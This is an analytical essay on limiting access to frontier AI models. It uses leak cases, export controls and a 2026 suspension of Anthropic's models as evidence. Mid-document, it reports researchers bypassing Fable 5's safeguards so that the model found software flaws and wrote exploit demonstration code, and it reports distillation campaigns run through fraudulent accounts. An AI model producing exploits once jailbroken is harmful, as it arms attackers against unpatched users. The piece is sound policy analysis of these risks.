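In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Approved researchers received files to run on their own computers. Within about a week, someone posted a link to the model files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could do nothing about those that people had already downloaded.

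Other developers quickly built on LLaMA. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran it on an ordinary laptop. The same month, a team at Stanford University trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Another academic group then produced Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, for about $300. University teams could get the weights legitimately, so not all of these projects needed the leak. But Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so using Vicuna required the original files, which the leak had made available to anyone.

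Two US senators warned Meta in a June 2023 letter that criminals could use LLaMA for fraud and malware. Nobody has publicly linked a major crime to the leaked weights but, as with GLM‑5.3, this is only weak evidence that criminals did not use them. LLaMA was also far weaker than the models of 2026, so its apparently harmless spread is little help in predicting what a leak of Mythos Preview would do.

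Meta's vetting kept LLaMA's weights from the public for about a week. The leak probably affected when the public got a model of this ability more than whether it got one. Other developers released open-weight models of similar ability in May 2023, and Meta released LLaMA's successor in July, free for most commercial uses, so the leak gave the public such a model two to four and a half months early.

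### Microsoft's early warnings

Software companies also give vetted organisations early information about flaws. The Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, tells security firms about flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can update their defences. Firms usually get the details two weeks before the patch and sign confidentiality agreements, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). The programme depends on every member keeping these details secret.

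Leaks have troubled the programme several times. TecnetOne, a security company, notes that Microsoft blamed a Chinese member in 2012 for leaking details of a critical Windows flaw. People also suspected a leak in 2021, during attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The third case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July 2025. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that some members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) had received details of the flaws only hours earlier. Microsoft published its first patch on 8 July, but it was incomplete, and the final fixes came on 21 July, after mass attacks had started. Attackers took over more than 400 servers. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers, and a third group based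 in China that used the flaws to deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The timing is suspicious but does not prove that a member leaked information. A researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in May, so people outside the programme already knew of it. Attackers might also have found it independently. But Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, part of the company that ran the contest, was sure that a leak had happened "somewhere". If the leak came from the programme, it gave the head start to attackers, who knew about the flaws while most users had neither a patch nor a warning.

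Microsoft could not take back what it had already told its members, but it now limits what it tells firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Paganini reports that these firms now get a general written description instead of sample code that demonstrates the flaw. They can still prepare some defences, but attackers would have more work to do if the description leaked.

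This policy responds to a risk that firms in the same country share. A reporting law applies to all of them, so even members acting in good faith may have to pass information on. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents the change as a response to repeated Chinese use of flaws in Microsoft's products.

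It will take a long time to learn whether the new rule works. Three suspected leaks in 17 years is one every five or six years. At that rate, there is about an 84% chance of a year without a leak even if the rule has no effect. Microsoft would need about 17 consecutive years without a leak before the chance of such a run fell to 5%.

### Cobalt Strike

Penetration testers use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate an attacker who has broken into a network. Its maker vets buyers before selling them a licence. Criminals avoided this vetting by downloading cracked copies, which had their licence checks disabled, from illegal marketplaces.

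Attackers used Cobalt Strike in dozens of ransomware attacks on healthcare institutions and in the 2022 attack on the government of Costa Rica, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Microsoft also found state groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

In 2023 Microsoft, a healthcare security association and Fortra, which now owns the program, got a US court order against the computers criminals used to run these attacks. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that the company's earlier actions disrupted the servers behind particular families of malware, while this one targeted misused copies of a legitimate product around the world. In July 2024 an operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries.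 The providers had taken down 593 of them (86%) by the time Fortra reported the results.

Fortra says that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in two years, which suggests that misuse can be reduced even after a leak. The leaked copies still exist, but attackers need servers to control the computers they infect, and investigators can find those servers and have them shut down. Fortra and its partners cut the average time from detection to takedown to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

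The 80% figure measures copies rather than attacks, and it does not cover other tools. Before the crackdown, some attackers had already switched to Sliver, a free alternative, or Brute Ratel, a commercial rival that criminals had also cracked. Fortra also has a commercial interest in showing that it has the problem under control, although more than one company and several police forces took part in the work.

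The method would be hard to apply to a leaked AI model. An attacker can use the model to write an exploit on a private computer, without ever connecting the model to a victim. Investigators can still try to take down the servers that attackers use later, but the attackers would keep the model.

### Exploits made for governments

Commercial surveillance vendors sell tools for breaking into phones, mostly to governments, and have legal and financial reasons to choose their customers carefully. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces how one such set of tools for iPhones spread during 2025 to users who were less and less selective about whom they targeted.

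| When | Who used Coruna | Whom they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance vendor | A few chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Any iPhone user who visited their fake finance websites |

The set contained 23 exploits. Criminals were using it to steal cryptocurrency about ten months after Google first saw part of it. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Google does not know how the tools changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Resale therefore seems a likelier motive than attracting subscribers, which is why a firm leaks flaws in Kannan and Telang's model.

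Apple had fixed the flaws long before the criminals began using Coruna. It worked only on iPhone software from December 2023 or earlier, so an owner who had installed updates during the previous year was safe from it. By the end of 2025, the criminals could reach only people whose software was nearly two years old, yet they still thought it worth building a large number of websites. The exploits had lost most of their value by the time the criminals got them, but retained some because many iPhones had not been updated.

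A newer set of exploits, DarkSword, spread faster. Several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups used it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). One of those groups was the Russian group that had used Coruna. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched them all by the time Google published its findings on 18 March 2026.

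Within a week, somebody posted a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Apostol (2026), in *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub*, warned that inexperienced hackers could now use it, which endangered hundreds of millions of devices with older software. By May, Schneier (2026), in *DarkSword Malware*, wrote that people were using the leaked version more broadly, but that regularly updated devices were safe.

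DarkSword became public about four months after Google first saw it used. Apple had used that time to prepare patches, whereas Microsoft's first SharePoint patch arrived a day after the attacks began and did not fully work. The damage from a leak depends heavily on how many users have already installed a fix. A leaked exploit becomes less effective as people update their software, but a leaked model stays effective because people can use it against newer versions.

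### Copying through proxy accounts

A model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's output. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can distill them too.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of getting around this restriction and collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

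| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |

The developers bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

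None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to each developer with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that saw the same activity. It also argues that the developers' progress depends "in significant part" on copying. This is harder to establish because it requires comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with all three developers, so it benefits if people believe the claim.

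The campaigns copied models that Anthropic sold freely in other countries, and none of the abilities Anthropic lists is specific to hacking. The campaigns do not show, then, that anyone could copy Mythos Preview in this way. A proxy service can open thousands of accounts for a public product, but to reach Mythos Preview it would have had to go through one of about fifty organisations, and millions of extra requests from one organisation would be hard to hide.

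Vetting alone is not enough, though. Fraudsters most often created accounts through Anthropic's programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and Anthropic tightened the checks on all three. The ID checks and evidence of past work it now requires for its security tiers should make a network of 20,000 accounts very expensive, but someone patiently copying a model might need only a few good accounts.

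If copying speeds up rivals, it also shortens the head start. In AISI's July tests, open models were about four to seven months behind closed ones, but nobody has measured how much longer the lag would have been without distillation.

### Services and files

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off anyone's access to it. In June, the White House asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that had just joined Glasswing, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware. Days later, Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Neither case involved a known leak by a partner, but both show how quickly a developer can cut off access to a hosted model.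 The second was also a blunt measure, since defenders lost access along with everyone else.

Nobody can do this with a file, and the cases differ in what the owner could still do after a leak.

| What got out | What the owner could do | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Mythos Preview | Close the access | Anything the intruders had saved |
| LLaMA's weights | Ask websites to remove copies | Copies on private computers |
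| Details of SharePoint flaws | Publish fixes and share less in future | Attackers' knowledge of the flaws |
| Copies of Cobalt Strike | Have attackers' servers shut down | The copies themselves |
| iPhone exploits | Repair the flaws | The danger to phones without updates |
| Claude's answers | Ban the accounts | Models already trained on the answers |

A developer can safely have far more partners if it keeps the model on its own computers than if it gives them the weights. Suppose it gives partners the weights and plans a six-month head start. Each partner has a 1% chance of leaking over the six months, with the risk spread evenly, and any leak ends the head start at once. The head start then lasts an average of 4.7 months with 50 partners and 2.6 months with 200. If the model stays on the developer's computers, a leak gives one group access until the developer notices, and everyone else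 still has to wait.

Adding partners also adds people who can repair software. With a hosted model, the extra repairs may well be worth the extra risk if the developer finds intruders quickly. With downloadable weights, defenders would lose about two of the 4.7 months they could otherwise expect if the number of partners rose from 50 to 200. This is a strong reason to give vetted users accounts instead of copies of the weights. It would no longer hold if someone stole the weights from the developer, because the thief would then have a copy of the hosted model too.

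### Leaks and successes that nobody reports

These cases cannot show how often restricted access fails. A leak on launch day makes headlines, but the news doesn't cover a partner that guards its access for six months and repairs its software. Anyone who judges restrictions by well-known incidents will therefore overestimate how often they fail.

Leaks that never became public bias this set of cases in the other direction. The public learned about LLaMA because someone posted a link, and about Coruna because criminals put it on websites that anyone could visit. A skilled group that used a stolen account for a few selected attacks would probably leave no public trace. Fast, careless spread is also easier to spot, so the typical leak may be slower than these.

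Even a complete record from Glasswing would leave a lot of uncertainty. If each of its roughly 200 organisations had a 1% chance of leaking in the six months after June, there would still be a 13% chance that none did, so a record with no leaks could not rule out the figure at the start of this section. It would make an average risk above about 1.5% per organisation unlikely, but only if every leak became known.

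Developers could improve on this by reporting results for every restricted programme, including those where nothing went wrong. For each programme, they would need to publish the number of organisations and users, how long they had access, how many suspected leaks the developer investigated, and how long it took to find and close each leak.

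## Evidence from export controls

Governments can also use export controls to decide who may use a powerful model. These controls sort people by location, nationality or company ownership, whether or not anyone has leaked or misused anything. The United States has applied them to satellites, encryption and computer chips, so their record is much longer than that of the AI companies' own programmes, and it is most useful for judging displacement.

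### How an export control sorts users

In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether a company needs a licence to export a civilian product with military uses. Its decision depends on the product, destination, recipient and intended use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that an export need not cross a border, since giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US may count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The bureau can also privately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

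Under these rules, a person is foreign if they are neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the US, and a company is foreign if it is incorporated outside the US. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in California is therefore foreign, but the American subsidiary of a Chinese company is not.

Anthropic stopped serving such subsidiaries in September 2025. It already refused to sell Claude in China, and it now barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. The Financial Times reported that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Z.ai immediately advertised a special offer for Claude customers who switched to its models, but nobody has published how many did. Anthropic later discovered about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that some excluded companies kept using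 Claude.

| Who is barred | American subsidiary of a Chinese company | Canadian engineer in California | American criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in certain countries | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Foreign nationals | Admitted | Barred | Admitted |
| Companies with certain owners | Barred | Admitted | Admitted |
| Anyone who fails a check of identity and purpose | Depends on the check | Depends on the check | Barred, if the check works |

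Nationality and ownership are easier to define than intentions, but barring users on those grounds reduces misuse efficiently only if the barred group misuses the model more than others do. Suppose half of a model's users are foreign. If they commit half of the misuse, barring them halves it, as barring a random half of users would, but if they commit 80% of it, barring them cuts it by 80%. No developer or government has published the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

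### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily show the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had meanwhile found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The researchers' report reached the government, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Its main demand, quoted in NewsTimes (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model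 to any foreign person "wherever located", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The letter did not bar Americans, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Integrators, which build the models into their own products, had the same problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model indirectly, through a sales platform or coding tool that passed requests on to it.

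The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore returned before the model with more safeguards, which makes sense only if the government trusted the list of users more than it trusted the safeguards.

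The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement made the model less useful for legitimate work. On 9 July, Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating to restore it to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

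### The dispute over the reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a rule about products that foreign military intelligence services might use, but did not explain why the controls were necessary. The fullest public explanation came a month later from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee the decision rested on an evaluation "of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Kessler would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. The bureau had not submitted the decision for review by other departments, and Kessler said it did not have to. The administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

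In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It added that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so applying the same standard to all of them would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

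Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reading an analysis of Amazon's work. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. He also warned that the action would help China. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the research.

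These objections are convincing about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but less so about what someone else might have obtained by developing the technique further, which could well have been the government's concern. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But a nationality rule is a poor answer to that danger too, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to apply the directive as written.

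The directive also raised the legal question of whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three bureau opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, stating that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's essay expresses doubt that this would be enough, because the rules already exempt compiled software, which experts can also reverse engineer with effort.

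A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. If courts accepted the customer's argument, the government could use export law to control weights but not hosted access, which is the easiest kind of access to withdraw.

### Customers approved by the government

OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, and initially offered it to only about twenty partner organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. The Associated Press described the partners as approved by the administration. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and argued that it kept the best tools from defenders and others. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one with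 "No law. No process. No oversight."

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers answered questions in Washington. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director took part in the review (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. A review this short can catch a defect in a model's safeguards, but it gives the first users almost no time to repair anything, as did Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM‑5.3.

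In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House planned to choose which companies get early access to future models, through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. In ChinaTechNews' reprint of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies this and says that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. But Kessler had told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

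A government may know of threats that a developer does not, and it can compare applicants across companies. But a list that officials can change at any time also gives every company on it a reason to stay in their favour, even on matters unrelated to misuse.

### Did customers move to Chinese models?

Many people expected the shutdown to help Chinese developers. Z.ai released GLM‑5.2 within days of the directive and declared that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in one day, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Some data on what customers did come from OpenRouter and Vercel, two services that pass developers' requests on to many models. Neither covers people who use Claude directly through Anthropic.

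*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study published on a personal website, compares each developer's weekly share of the tokens (pieces of text) that users sent through OpenRouter. It gives Z.ai's share before GLM‑5.2 as zero, but its daily counts for an older Z.ai model imply a share of one to two per cent. The table therefore uses one to two per cent.

| Developer | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, Fable 5 released and withdrawn | 23–29 June |
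|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | about 2% | about 1% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The figures don't establish the study's conclusion that Z.ai took most of the 3.1 points of traffic share that Anthropic lost after its best week. Compared with the week before Fable 5 was released, Anthropic lost only 1.5 points, while DeepSeek lost 6.8 and Google 3.2, so Z.ai may have taken more business from other Chinese developers than from Anthropic. Total traffic was also growing fast, and Anthropic's models handled about a fifth more text in late June than in early June.

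The daily counts are more informative because they cover three days after the shutdown when Fable 5 was gone and GLM‑5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. Traffic to the older GLM‑5.1 fell on those days, from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion, when it should have risen if developers urgently wanted a Chinese substitute. Two of the days were a weekend, but traffic was below normal on Monday too. Traffic to Z.ai's models jumped only on 16 June, when GLM‑5.2 arrived. The new model probably contributed more to that jump than the shutdown did, since most people who lost Fable 5 could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which was never restricted.

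Vercel's data show a similar pattern. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of its release, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Open-weight models had already grown from 11% of Vercel's traffic in April to 29% in June, or about nine points a month. Their growth did not speed up after the shutdown, as they rose seven points in July to 36%.

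Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July, from under 4% to 8.6%. Nearly all of the growth went to Moonshot and Z.ai. But Google accounted for most of the share that the leading American developers lost, and Anthropic's share rose from 61% in June to 65% in July, the same as in May.

Vercel also found that Fable 5's daily traffic returned to its old level in July, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. That proportion doesn't show how many of the original teams left for good. If 100 teams tried the model in its first four days and all of them came back, 900 newcomers over the whole of July would produce the same proportion. Vercel did not publish the share of original teams that returned, which would measure the loss.

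American companies were moving to Chinese models well before June, mainly because of price. A million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, according to Gordon. In every week from early February, US companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their traffic to Chinese models, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Services like OpenRouter attract developers who shop around, so their figures overstate the shift among businesses in general. Fortune (2026) reports that among customers of the payments company Ramp that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open models rose only from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

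There is good evidence of a shift to Chinese models but very little that the directive caused it. OpenRouter or Vercel could test this by comparing later use of GLM‑5.2 between accounts that used Fable 5 before 12 June and similar accounts that had never used Fable 5. This would only measure displacement among ordinary customers, and an attacker who had hoped to trick Fable 5 might be much quicker to switch to an open model with weaker safeguards.

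The longer-term effects may be larger. Companies and governments that saw a model become unavailable overnight have reason to keep an alternative ready, and officials outside the US have reason to pay for one of their own. The alternative need not be Chinese, since Japan considered relying on OpenAI instead of Anthropic for its cyber defence. Nineteen days is far too short to show whether a control leads someone to build a substitute that would not otherwise exist, so the older cases are better evidence on that question.

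### Satellites

In the 1990s, American companies could export commercial communications satellites under rules for civilian goods. Congress changed this after two manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, gave Chinese engineers technical advice following failed rocket launches. From March 1999, the State Department regulated the satellites and their parts as weapons. A European satellite containing a controlled American component then needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket.

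The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by designing satellites that it advertised as free of such components. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Apstar 6, in April 2005. Chinese rockets appear to have launched no Western-built commercial satellites in the nearly six years before that, so the control did keep them out of this business until then.

The export control also hurt American satellite manufacturers. Industry estimates put their share of world satellite revenue at roughly 60% in the late 1990s and roughly 40% a decade later. Customers order only about twenty large commercial satellites a year, so chance alone can easily move a single year's share by ten points, but it is less likely to explain a decline sustained over a decade. However, European manufacturers were already strong, and demand collapsed with the telecommunications bust of 2001, so nobody can say how much of the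 decline the control caused.

The substitute was less independent than advertised. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without the right licences. Thales Alenia Space, which had inherited Alcatel's satellites, stopped offering the "free" version. In 2014 the US moved most commercial satellites back to civilian rules but kept the ban on exports to China.

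This case supports both the claim that controls create substitutes and the claim that they slow their targets. A six-year delay would be very long in AI. The delay was possible here because only a few companies in the world could build such satellites, each satellite took years to design, and nobody could download a copy.

### Export-grade encryption

Encryption was much easier to copy. Through most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export only products with weak keys, usually 40 bits long, so Netscape offered Americans a strong version of its web browser and everyone else a weak one. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France found one of these keys by trial and error in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. Finding a 128-bit key, the length used in the strong version, would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

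People abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it despite the export control. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had spread around the world since 1991, and an Australian programmer wrote the library that later became OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption programs. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, of which at least 167 used strong methods. But most ordinary users kept whatever came with their browser. The control therefore worked best against people who weren't trying to get around it, which would be a poor result if the aim were to stop criminals.

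The US largely lifted the limits in January 2000. Programmers left support for the weak keys in their software so that it would still work with old products, and few people thought about the weak keys again until 2015.

In March 2015, researchers revealed an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, could change the browser's message to request the old export method. Many servers answered with a 512-bit key, and a bug led several major browsers to accept it although they had never requested it. The attacker could then break the key for about $100 of cloud computing and read the traffic. Servers often reused the same key for a long time, so breaking one key could expose many visitors. When the researchers scanned the web, more than a third of servers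 with trusted certificates still supported export keys.

Logjam, which another team revealed that May, used a different export method. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute.

Neither attack is known to have caused serious harm, and both required the attacker to be positioned between the victim and the website. But fifteen years after the policy ended, they exposed Americans as well as the foreigners the limits were meant to affect, because the strong products still contained the weak option.

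Tiered AI models similarly need a mechanism that decides which level of safeguards each request gets, and an attacker can target that mechanism instead of the safeguards. It might also fail by accident, for instance if an integrator sends public requests through an account with vetted access. Developers can reduce these risks by removing old settings once nobody needs them, which is easier for a hosted model than it was for millions of web servers.

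### Chips

The US began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The first version still allowed slightly weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these, the H800. In 2025 the government first required licences for another such chip, the H20, and then allowed sales again. It is hard to say what the controls achieved because their strength kept changing.

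In January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader rule with three tiers of countries. The US and 18 close allies could buy chips largely without limits. Most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were to get almost none. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not those of open-weight models.

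The rule would have been a useful test of tiered access between countries, but the Trump administration announced its repeal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the repeal left the underlying legal powers in place, and the government used them for its letter to Anthropic a year later.

The clearest evidence that export controls can slow a target comes from Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2020 the US barred chip factories around the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. The company's revenue fell 29% the next year, from 891 billion to 637 billion yuan, partly because pressure from the controls had led it to sell its cheaper phone brand. In 2023 it returned to the market with a phone that used an advanced Chinese-made chip, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to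 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 level.

Chinese AI developers were also short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. A year later, Z.ai, which the Commerce Department had put on its trade blacklist in 2025, still managed to produce GLM‑5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware cautions that this does not mean the chips had caught up with Nvidia's.

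*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. Around the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a total loss of about $130 billion. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. Anthropic's shutdown was an extreme case of the same behaviour, where a company cuts off more people than the rule requires because telling them apart is costly or risky.

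Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a shift towards open software. They compared how often GitHub developers "forked" language-model repositories, or copied them in order to modify them, before and after major US policy events. Repositories associated with China gained 0.143 forks a week each, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the US, a difference of about seven forks per repository in a year. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited computing power. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need fewer chips, such as compressing models.

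The comparison with American repositories accounts for worldwide trends, such as the excitement over ChatGPT, which came out less than two months after the first chip controls, but not for trends specific to China, where the government was already promoting open-source software in 2021. Forks also measure interest rather than capability. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as consistent with a reaction to the controls and do not claim to have proved one.

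An export control can slow its target at first and create a strong competitor later. Suppose that a control initially cuts a country's yearly progress by 30%, and that rising domestic investment restores five percentage points each year. After six years, the country is progressing at its old rate but is 0.9 years behind where it would have been. If the investment keeps growing, the country catches up after twelve years and then moves ahead. Researchers studying the case after three years and after fifteen could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the period studied.

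For misuse in the next year or so, the early slowdown matters most. Suppose chip controls lengthened the lag of open models from five months to seven. If defenders with a head start fix half the remaining flaws every three months, 20% of flaws would still be open when the open model arrives, instead of 31%. But the controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights, since open models can attract users and outside improvements that a company with few chips could not get otherwise. A capability that everyone can download could easily lead to more misuse than one that arrives two months earlier but stays on its developer's computers. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights, so it is unknown how much the controls contributed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls may slow the training of the next substitute but cannot stop anyone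 from publishing a model that is already trained.

### Chinese models in American companies, and China's own controls

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, chose the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to keep the Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure and to support American open models.

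Counts of companies that select Chinese models directly will miss those who use them through integrators. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi (Fortune, 2026), so programmers who chose an American product were using a Chinese model. Public records have a similar gap. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, but US patents hardly ever do. This may be because lawyers prefer not to draw attention to the models.

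The chairs do not cite the June shutdown as a reason for the trend, and this omission is consistent with the usage data. Their proposal would restrict the Chinese substitutes as well as the original models. This might keep Chinese models out of power stations and government offices, but it would have little effect on criminals, who can download the same weights without telling anyone.

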